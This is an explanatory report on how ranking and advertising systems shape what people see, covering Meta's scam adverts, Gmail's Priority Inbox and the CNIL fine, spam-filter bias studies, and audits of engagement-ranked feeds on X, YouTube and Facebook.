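According to Reuters, in early 2025 Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

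Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because users stopped reporting them when it achieved little. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

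After the first article, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. Reuters then published a second investigation, into adverts that Chinese companies bought to reach people abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024, but Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Fraudsters may have changed their methods, but the fall and rise suggest that the number of scam adverts people see depends considerably on how hard Meta tries to stop them.

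## What do ranking and advertising do inside Gmail?

Gmail, Google's email service, predicts which messages a user will open or answer, much as a social feed predicts likes and replies. Google designed these predictions to help people get through their mail faster, and there is little evidence that they harm anyone. The best-documented harm comes from advertising. France's data protection regulator found that Google had put adverts that looked like emails into people's inboxes without their consent. Republicans accuse Gmail's spam filter of political bias. Researchers found that the filter treated Republican and Democratic emails very differently, but they did not establish why.

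### How Gmail sorts a message

Every message first passes through a spam filter, which checks whether the sender controls the address it writes from, what the message contains, and how people have treated the sender's earlier mail. Since February 2024, Google has told anyone who sends Gmail addresses about 5,000 or more messages a day to keep the share reported as spam below 0.3%. The filter takes into account other people's reports as well as the user's own, so someone can lose a newsletter they like because strangers complained about it.

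Gmail can then sort the remaining mail into tabs such as Primary, Promotions and Social, which Google introduced in 2013. Tabs are on by default in most of the world, but people in the European Economic Area have to turn them on.

Priority Inbox, launched in 2010, separates important mail from the rest. Google's *Email Overload?* (2010) told users that it looks at whom they email most and which messages they open and reply to. Three Google engineers, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain the method. For each message, the software estimates the probability that the user will act on it, for example by opening or answering it, within a set period after it arrives. In simplified form:

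p = 1 / (1 + e^−(G + U))

G is a score based on patterns across all Gmail users, and U is an adjustment for the individual user. In an invented example, a newsletter has a G of −1. With no adjustment, the predicted chance of a response is 27%. If the user reads every issue, U might be +2, which raises the chance to 73%. Gmail marks the message as important if its score passes a threshold that also differs between users.

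The engineers tested the system on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand as important or unimportant. The general model got 45% of them wrong. Adding personal scores cut the error rate to 38%, and adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%. People mostly mark a message when Gmail has misjudged it, so these rates overstate the errors on ordinary mail. In a separate test, about 80% of the system's predictions of whether people would act on a message were correct.

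But Aberdeen and colleagues found that many people open a lot of mail that is "interesting" rather than "important". People also differed greatly in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and their behaviour did not reveal this preference. The engineers therefore gave manual corrections more weight than ordinary clicks. They also found that predictions were two or three percentage points more accurate for people who actively used Priority Inbox, presumably because people are more likely to open a message that Gmail has put in the important section.

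Priority Inbox ranks mail by predicted engagement, yet Google judged it partly by whether people spent less time on email. About 2,000 employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reports a saving of 15% among Gmail users generally. These figures are weak evidence of a benefit, because in both comparisons people chose whether to use the feature, and those who did may already have been more efficient. Priority Inbox does show that a company can use engagement predictions without trying to increase the time people spend.

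### Newer rankings and AI features

In March 2025 Google began ordering Gmail search results by "most relevant" instead of showing the newest first. The ranking is based on how recent a message is, which emails the user clicks most and whom they contact often, and users can switch back to "most recent". In September 2025 Google added a "most relevant" order for the Promotions tab, which ranks senders the user seems to care about higher. This should help someone find a useful discount among hundreds of offers. It could also keep a favourite shop at the top for someone who is trying to spend less, although Google has published no data on either effect.

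In January 2026 Google announced Gmail features based on Gemini, its family of AI models. They can summarise long conversations and answer questions about a user's mail. An "AI Inbox", which Google first gave to a small group of testers, puts suggested tasks and summaries ahead of the list of messages.

| Feature | What the software decides | Signals from the user's own behaviour | Other signals |
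|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Inbox or spam folder | Marking mail as spam or not spam | Sender's identity and record, content, other people's reports |
| Tabs | Which tab a message goes to | Moving messages between tabs | Type of sender, content |
| Priority Inbox | Whether a message is important | Opening, replying, labelling, manual corrections | Words in the message, patterns across all users |
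| "Most relevant" search | Order of results | Clicks, frequent contacts | How recent a message is, match with the query |
| AI Inbox | Which tasks and people come first | Whom the user emails often, saved contacts | Relationships inferred from the text of messages |

A summary can hide more than a ranking can. If Priority Inbox ranks a message too low, the user can still find it further down the list, but someone who reads only a summary may not learn about a deadline it left out.

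Google used to scan Gmail messages to choose adverts, and announced in 2017 that it would stop. Its privacy policy later promised not to personalise adverts using content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. MacSouverain's *Ton Gmail au service de la pub Google, l'Europe attend son tour* (2026) reports that the version that took effect on 16 October 2026 makes an exception for people who choose to connect these services to Google Search, and that Google is already testing such adverts. According to *La nouvelle politique de confidentialité de Google*, the exception covers anyone who turns on Personal Intelligence, which lets Google's AI draw on a user's data from several services. The feature is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, though MacSouverain notes that the French version of the policy already contains the exception.

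### Adverts that look like emails

In August 2022 the privacy group noyb complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of three Gmail users. Inspectors turned on Gmail's tabs in a test account and found adverts between the messages in Promotions and Social. The CNIL's *Deliberation of restricted committee No SAN-2025-004* (2025) describes each advert as taking up a line the same size as an email, with the sender's name and the subject in the same style. On a computer, the only differences were that the advert had a green "advertisement" label and no date or checkbox. Clicking it opened the full advert in the form of an email.

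Google chose these adverts by auction and put them at the top and in the middle of the list, so they also benefited from the position effect. Only people who used the tabs saw them, so someone who turned on the tabs to reduce clutter got adverts as well. Google did not mention the adverts in the window that offered the feature.

On 1 September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million, split between Google LLC (€200 million) and Google Ireland (€125 million). The fine also covers a second breach, which concerned cookies. Until October 2023, Google made it harder for people creating an account to refuse cookies for personalised adverts than to accept them. Even after fixing this, Google did not clearly tell them that they could not have an account without some advertising cookies. The CNIL did not say how much of the fine was for the Gmail adverts.

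The CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), a summary of the regulator's decision, says that 53 million people saw the unlawful adverts. The full decision is more cautious, because the regulator counted accounts and one person can have several. The cookie breach, for example, affected more than 74 million accounts, more than the population of France. The number of people who saw the adverts is therefore probably lower than 53 million, but still very large.

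The CNIL gave Google six months to stop showing adverts between emails without prior consent and to obtain valid consent for advertising cookies. After that, each of the two companies would owe €100,000 for every day of delay, or about €36 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about €312 billion in 2024. The law allowed a fine of up to 2% of that revenue, or roughly €6.2 billion, and the CNIL imposed about 0.1%.

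### Why inbox adverts need consent

Under a 2002 EU directive, a company generally needs people's consent before it sends them marketing by email. Consent has to be free, specific and informed, so a general agreement to see adverts isn't enough. The main exception lets a business email its own customers about similar products.

The directive did not clearly cover adverts that appear in an inbox but were not sent as emails. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question on 25 November 2021 in a dispute between two German energy suppliers, StWL and eprimo. Adverts for eprimo had appeared among people's messages in a free email service, with a grey background and the word "Anzeige" (advertisement) in place of the date. The court held that such adverts use email for direct marketing and therefore need consent, even if the recipients are chosen at random.

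The court reasoned that these adverts take up lines normally reserved for private mail. People have to deal with them one by one, as they do with spam, and may click on one by mistake. The rule does not cover a banner beside the list, because it does not get in the way of reading mail like this.

Google argued that the French case was different because its adverts were not technically emails. Users, it said, could not search for them, move them or reply to them. The CNIL answered that the deciding factor was where people saw them. Google also said it had kept the adverts out of the Primary tab, but the CNIL pointed out that the other tabs contain mail people want. Its inspectors had found property alerts they had signed up for in their own Promotions and Social tabs. Users also have to check these tabs because Google's software decides which messages go there.

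Google redesigned the adverts in April 2023, adding images and the advertiser's logo. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Google, 76% of people said the new adverts were not difficult to tell apart from emails. Up to 24% may therefore have had difficulty, and the survey did not cover the earlier design, which looked more like email. The CNIL held that both versions required consent because both appeared in the list of messages.

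The evidence that Google lacked consent is strong. Google did not dispute what the inspectors had seen, and neither its account sign-up pages nor its Gmail settings asked people to agree to adverts in their inbox. The adverts' resemblance to emails is also well documented. However, the CNIL did not measure how many people mistook an advert for an email, how much time they lost or whether the mistake led them to buy anything.

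### Google's appeal

After the decision, Google said that people had always been able to control the adverts they saw, and that it had already changed its sign-up process and how it presents adverts in Gmail. In January 2026 it said it had appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (Newman, 2026, *Google seeks to overturn record French €325M privacy fine*). The six-month deadline passed in early March, and it isn't publicly clear whether Google has complied in full or paid any daily penalties.

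The same court has since ruled against the French telecoms company Orange in a similar case. In 2024 the CNIL had fined Orange €50 million, partly for showing adverts in the form of emails in its email service. Musset (2026), in *Publicités et cookies*, reports that the court upheld the whole fine on 16 October 2026 and agreed that adverts resembling real emails need prior consent. The ruling makes it harder for Google to win on the main point, though Google can still argue that its tabs and redesigned adverts make its case different.

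Orange also relied on a June ruling by France's Constitutional Council. According to Hogan Lovells' *The constitutional censure of the cumulative enforcement regime*, the Council objected to a system in which several authorities could punish a company for the same marketing offence. The Council gave parliament until 31 October 2027 to change the law. The Conseil d'État rejected Orange's argument, so Google is unlikely to escape its fine on this ground.

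Orange had already moved the adverts in its email service to a fixed banner below the list of messages, and the CNIL accepted that this no longer counted as marketing by email. The rule therefore limits disguised and intrusive adverts but still lets free email services earn money from advertising.

### Does the spam filter favour one party?

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University, tested how spam filters treated campaign emails. The researchers created 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed up for emails from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates, and received more than 318,000 emails between July and November 2020.

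In accounts where no one acted on the mail, Gmail sent about 68% of emails from Republican candidates to the spam folder, compared with about 8% of those from Democrats. Outlook, by contrast, marked about 96% of Democratic emails and 75% of Republican emails as spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14 percentage points higher for Democrats. The differences remained among emails with similar characteristics.

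The researchers said they had no reason to think the companies had created the differences deliberately. Muhammad Shahzad, one of them, later told the Washington Post that Gmail's bias almost disappeared once users started marking which messages were spam. The headline figures therefore apply best to people who never correct the filter. Google replied that political affiliation does not affect how Gmail classifies mail, and that the filter adjusts to what users do.

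A spam filter that ignores party can still produce unequal results. Suppose two campaigns each send a million emails. The first writes only to people who signed up, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) report the email as spam. The second uses a rented list, and 5,000 people (0.5%) report it. A filter with a limit of 0.3% will send only the second campaign's emails to spam, whichever party it belongs to. Outside researchers can match emails by their visible features, but they can't see the complaint rates, which Google keeps.

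The senders' habits are unlikely to explain everything, because Outlook and Yahoo received mail from the same candidates and their filters leaned the other way. The companies may weigh the same signals differently, or their users may report different messages. If Gmail's users lean towards the Democrats and report Republican emails more often, a filter that learns from those reports could hide Republican emails from people who want them. That would be a bias even if nobody at Google intended it. Researchers could test for it by using new addresses to send messages that are identical except for the party named. To establish intent, they would also need evidence of what Google's staff knew and decided.

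In 2022, Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, that the filtering was an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission accepted that Google ran its spam filter for commercial rather than electoral reasons, and dismissed the complaint in January 2023. The Republican National Committee also sued, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2023 and dismissed a revised version in 2024. Neither outcome proves that the filter is neutral, since a filter that treats the parties unequally can still be lawful.

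The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revived the issue in August 2025, when he warned Alphabet in a letter that filtering mail by party could break consumer protection law. He relied on press reports that Gmail had flagged messages linking to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, but not similar messages linking to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The letter made no finding and contained no new measurements. Google said its filters apply the same signals to every sender, including how often users mark the sender's mail as spam. The security journalist Brian Krebs then reported that WinRed emails were reaching far more "spam traps", unused addresses that no one should be writing to, than ActBlue emails were. That supports Google's explanation for 2025, but it doesn't explain the gap in 2020.

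### How senders adapt

Companies and campaigns adjust their emails to what people open and click, as creators adjust posts to suit a feed. Many senders include a tracking pixel, a tiny invisible image stored on the sender's server. When the reader's email program fetches the image, the sender learns that someone has opened the message. Senders can use this information in A/B tests to choose subject lines.

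Ranking email by engagement can reward deception. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined more than 300,000 American political emails in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*. The typical sender used at least one manipulative tactic in 43% of its emails to get people to open them. Some senders wrote sensational subject lines, and others altered the "From" line so that the email looked like part of an existing conversation. When someone opens such an email, the sender learns that the trick worked, and Gmail's software may also count the open as a sign that the message mattered.

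The same pressures can improve email, because a sender whose messages may go to spam if people ignore or report them has a reason to remove uninterested people from its list and make unsubscribing easy. Opens have also become a less reliable measure, because since 2021 Apple's Mail app has been able to load images in advance, whether or not anyone reads the message. In October 2026 Orange began letting people switch off tracking pixels in its emails to follow the CNIL's recommendations, according to ABC Bourse's *Orange propose de désactiver les pixels de suivi dans ses e-mails* (2026).

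### Emails that bring people back

Other online services use email to bring people back to their sites. A social network may email a user to say that someone has viewed their profile, and a shop may remind them of a basket they left without paying. Push notifications have the same purpose. These messages let a ranking system reach people who have closed the app, which a feed alone can't do.

Sending more emails and notifications does not always increase use. Zhao, Narita and colleagues (2018), in *Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest*, describe software that decides how many of each a user should get. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, designed it to increase long-term engagement, so it had to account for the risk that an annoyed user might unsubscribe. Pinterest sent considerably fewer messages than under its previous system, and people used the site more. In this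 case, sending fewer messages served both the company and users who wanted a quieter inbox, though the target was still engagement.

With users' permission, LinkedIn, a professional network, emailed their contacts invitations to join. It then sent up to two reminders, which some users said they had never agreed to. They complained partly that the reminders made them look like pests to people they knew, and LinkedIn settled a lawsuit over the practice for $13 million in 2015.

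Gmail's tabs protect people from some of this by keeping many such messages out of Primary. There is much less evidence on whether Gmail's own ranking makes anyone check email too often. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (2015), Kushlev and Dunn asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another, and people reported less stress in the week with limits. The experiment didn't change how software ordered their mail, so it can't show whether Gmail's ranking adds to the stress or relieves it. Much email use also comes from work and other obligations, which would remain if Gmail listed every message by date.

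## Which posts do engagement-ranked feeds amplify, and do users want them?

Several audits of X have found more anger and political hostility in its ranked feed than in a chronological one. In the most detailed audit, users wanted the political posts in the ranked feed slightly less than those in the chronological feed. The evidence is more mixed on whether ranked feeds favour one party, unreliable news or extremism. Facebook's treatment of news shows how much a company can change what people see by altering its ranking.

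### How researchers measure amplification

To find out whether a feed amplifies angry posts, researchers need to know how many angry posts people would have seen without the ranking. Most use a chronological feed as the baseline. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, define the measure as:

amplification = (reach in the ranked feed ÷ reach in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

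Reach is the number of people who saw at least one post from a given group, such as one party's politicians, adjusted for how many people use each feed. Amplification of 0% means people are equally likely to see the group's posts in either feed, and 100% means they are twice as likely to see them in the ranked feed.

The choice of baseline can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Suppose 10% of posts from accounts a user follows are political, and 20% of posts from strangers are. A feed that took half its posts from each source at random would be 15% political. Compared with a feed of followed accounts only, it would seem to amplify politics by 50%, although it does not rank political posts any higher than others. X's For You feed includes many posts from strangers and its chronological Following feed includes none, so comparing them measures the effect of switching feeds, not of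 ranking alone. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours frequent posters and past recommendations may have influenced whom the user follows.

A company can make the strongest comparison, because it can randomly assign millions of users to one feed or the other and record what they see. But it also decides whether to run the test and whether to publish the results. Outside researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds. This captures what real people see, but the volunteers are few and may not be typical. Researchers can also create automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and control whom they follow and what they like. They can easily create many of these accounts, but a feed that adapts to behaviour may show them different posts than it would show a person.

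Auditors rarely read a platform's source code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 audits in which only one team had inspected source code, and that team studied news apps. Bekavac and Mayer traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published much more.

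### Anger, hostility and what users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users whether they wanted the posts Twitter chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked timeline would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

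Participants then rated these tweets, about 20 each, in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said how far left or right the tweet leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Because each person supplied both timelines, differences between people cannot explain the results.

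| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings towards their own side | +0.08 |
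| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary. As a rough guide, if the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.75 would mean that a ranked political tweet was angrier than a chronological one about 70% of the time, and an effect of −0.18 would mean that readers preferred the ranked tweet about 45% of the time. In both cases, 50% would mean no difference. The ranked political tweets were therefore much angrier than the chronological ones, but users wanted them only slightly less.

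On average, participants rated tweets in the ranked timeline slightly higher than those in the chronological one. The ranked tweets made them somewhat happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline, but that extra time would be weak evidence that they wanted its political posts.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

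However, it achieved this mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the ranked timeline. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. The researchers could also choose from only about 20 tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce.

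The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one differs from scrolling past them. GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when the researchers had it judge the tweet authors' anger, partisanship and hostility, so those findings do not rest only on the participants' politics. But the finding about what people wanted assumes that they reported their preferences accurately. The audit also recorded immediate reactions to single tweets, which may not last.

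### Does the ranking favour one political side?

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, compared this group with a sample of other users. They measured how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. There was no significant difference in Germany. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

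The researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Results for parties and individuals can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach 100 people in the chronological timeline, with no overlap, and 200 people in the ranked one. If the ranked timeline shows each politician to a different 200 people, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400. If it shows both to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200. Each politician's own amplification is 100% in both cases. The result for parties therefore does not mean that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

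The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological timelines still saw posts that others had found in ranked timelines and shared. It also could not explain the gap between left and right.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for an explanation in the data from Milli and colleagues' audit. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of them each account reached. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 of the 376 participants and the ranked timelines of 179. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological timeline were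 news organisations, including the Associated Press and Fox News, but none of those six was in the top ten of the ranked timeline.

The right's gains disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, as did those Musk engaged with. This suggests that Twitter's software did not reward right-wing views as such. Left-wing politicians may still have been at a disadvantage, though, if agitation and Musk's attention mostly helped the right. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't establish that changing an account's style would change its reach.

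Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) reported more lopsided figures in a German audit, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*. They set up two automated accounts that followed 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties, and saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour for four weeks in January 2025.

| Party | Share of politicians' posts written | Share of politicians' posts in For You |
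|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| SPD (centre left, leading the government) | 12.5% | 1% |

The audit's baseline is how much each party's politicians posted, not what a chronological feed would have shown. AfD posts also drew more likes and reposts on average, so a feed ranked by engagement would favour them even if it took no account of party. Musk had begun publicly supporting the AfD in December, which may have added to that engagement. The AfD and BSW kept an advantage after adjusting for engagement, but the statistical model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared. The audit is good evidence that X could show a German user a very unbalanced feed, but it used only two nearly identical accounts, so it is weak evidence of what most Germans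 saw.

### Toxic and polarising posts

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make automated accounts behave more like people. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, a home city and political views based on census and survey data. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to choose how the persona would respond to each post, for example by liking it or following its author. Every account used both the For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

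The researchers counted a post as polarising if it set social or political groups against each other in moral terms, for example by describing one as a threat. They used separate software to detect toxic language.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
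| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Chance could explain this difference.

The percentages are relative. Per 1,000 posts in each feed, an average account would see about 54 toxic ones in For You and 39 in Following. For polarising posts, which set groups against each other, the figures are about 185 and 140, a larger absolute difference.

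The rise in toxic posts occurred in the feeds of left-leaning accounts. X may have shown them more attacks from the other side, or they may have followed politer people, which would make the same For You feed a bigger increase over the posts from people they followed. The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning accounts, so X was not simply showing each side posts it agreed with. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had no consistent effect across personas.

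All the accounts were new and were encouraged to respond to at least one post in five, which may differ from how people use X. The data also predate X's 2026 ranking model. Even so, the audit's finding on hostile content matches that of Milli and colleagues. The two audits were done almost two years apart, one with AI personas and the other with real users, so a quirk of either method is less likely to have produced the result.

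### Unreliable news

A feed can contain angrier posts without linking to more extreme or less reliable news outlets. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the news in X's ranked and chronological timelines for 243 users in late 2023. A browser extension recorded their normal use for a week, then showed them only the ranked timeline for one week and only the chronological timeline for another, in random order. The ranked timeline contained fewer links to news. The outlets it did link to were less extreme, less aligned with the user's politics and slightly more reliable; the researchers had predicted the opposite for all three measures.

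Both results can be right because Wang and colleagues rated news outlets, while Milli and colleagues' participants rated individual posts. A furious post can link to a reputable newspaper or contain no link.

Li and Gao compared real posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news. Under Twitter's 2023 value model, predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of predicted replies. In Li and Gao's simulation of that model, scaling down the scores of posts with too few predicted replies and quotes cut the share of exposure going to posts that linked to unreliable sites by 5% to 8%.

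Li and Gao claim that posts linking to unreliable sites got more views than they would have under a rule that required replies. This is narrower than claiming that X favours misinformation. In the real data, those posts got about a third as many views on average as posts linking to mainstream news. The remedy assumes that replies are more thoughtful than likes, which is doubtful, since people also reply to insult each other.

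### Does YouTube lead viewers to extreme channels?

Critics have long suspected YouTube of gradually leading viewers to extreme videos. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations between channels and described routes to the alt-right, a far-right movement. In early 2019, Whittaker and colleagues ran automated accounts on YouTube and Reddit. YouTube showed more extreme content to an account that interacted mainly with far-right videos, but they found no comparable effect on Reddit.

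These audits show that recommendations can reinforce an interest in extreme material. They are weaker evidence that YouTube creates that interest, because a chain of recommendations does not show how many viewers follow it, and an account built to watch far-right videos simulates someone who is already interested in them.

Later studies focused more on viewers' own choices. As Milli and colleagues summarise them, people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links on other websites, which suggests that they were looking for such content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2023 and described the typical viewers as already resentful. YouTube may still have played a part, since its recommendations may have introduced viewers to the channels they later subscribed to.

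Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used pairs of automated accounts to try to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own preferences. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, one account in each pair behaved like a real user while the other followed recommendations at random. The difference between them gives an estimate of what the recommendations add to the user's preferences. Users' preferences had more influence than the recommendations on how partisan their viewing was.

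The evidence therefore suggests that YouTube does not commonly turn moderate viewers into extremists, but it does not rule out harm to a minority. Wang and colleagues note that audits have consistently found signs of radicalisation for a small proportion of users who are already politically extreme, and on a service as large as YouTube that can be many people.

### How one ranking decision changed Facebook

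In February 2021 Facebook said it would test showing people less news and political content. It extended the policy worldwide in 2022 and ended it in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and the reactions to them.

Average reactions per post fell by about 78%, from roughly 2,400 in the year that included the 2020 election to 520 between mid-2023 and early 2024. The organisations did not post less, and reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose over the same period. Starting from an election year makes the fall look larger, but reactions still fell by about two-thirds compared with the two years before April 2020.

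Facebook's decision is the most likely cause of most of the decline. People might also have lost interest in news, but the number of Americans using Facebook held fairly steady, and so did visits to the websites of the outlets the researchers had data on. Reactions are only a stand-in for views.

The policy affected low-quality outlets most. When it ended, average reactions rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, and the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets rather than the highest-quality ones. Donald Trump's return to office at almost the same time may have contributed to the rise.

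Facebook's 2018 change in favour of "meaningful social interactions" may have affected politics less directly. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) identified the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and analysed 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher, in relative terms, than the paper's model predicted it would have been without the change. An increase of that size would raise a political share of 18%, the study's average, to about 21%.

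The number of political posts barely changed, so their share rose because there were fewer posts about other things. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But they counted what pages and groups published, not what Facebook's ranking showed, so their data fit better with the explanation that some non-political pages posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The estimated effect grew to 22% by the fourth year, though by then the pandemic and the 2020 election could also have contributed.

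Zaman and colleagues found that the 2021 policy hardly affected the amount of political content or its share of posts. This is consistent with the collapse in reactions that Talaga and colleagues measured, because a newspaper can keep posting at the same rate while Facebook shows its posts to far fewer people.

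## Do feed algorithms change political opinions?

Feed algorithms can change political opinions, but they had no measurable effect in most experiments. Large changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on users' attitudes. On X in 2023, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved somewhat to the right on current issues, while people who switched the other way did not change. These experiments compared individuals over weeks or months, so they could miss slower effects or effects on a whole society.

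### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. They recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly gave some volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram from 24 September to 23 December. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics, including non-political posts.

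| Source of posts in the Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's politics | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposes the user's politics | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed also increased the share of Facebook posts people saw from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced the share of uncivil posts by almost half. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

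Neither experiment had a significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The chronological feed did not significantly change people's positions on issues, their knowledge of the election or whether they voted. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims, and could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, but not a smaller one. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 55% of it.

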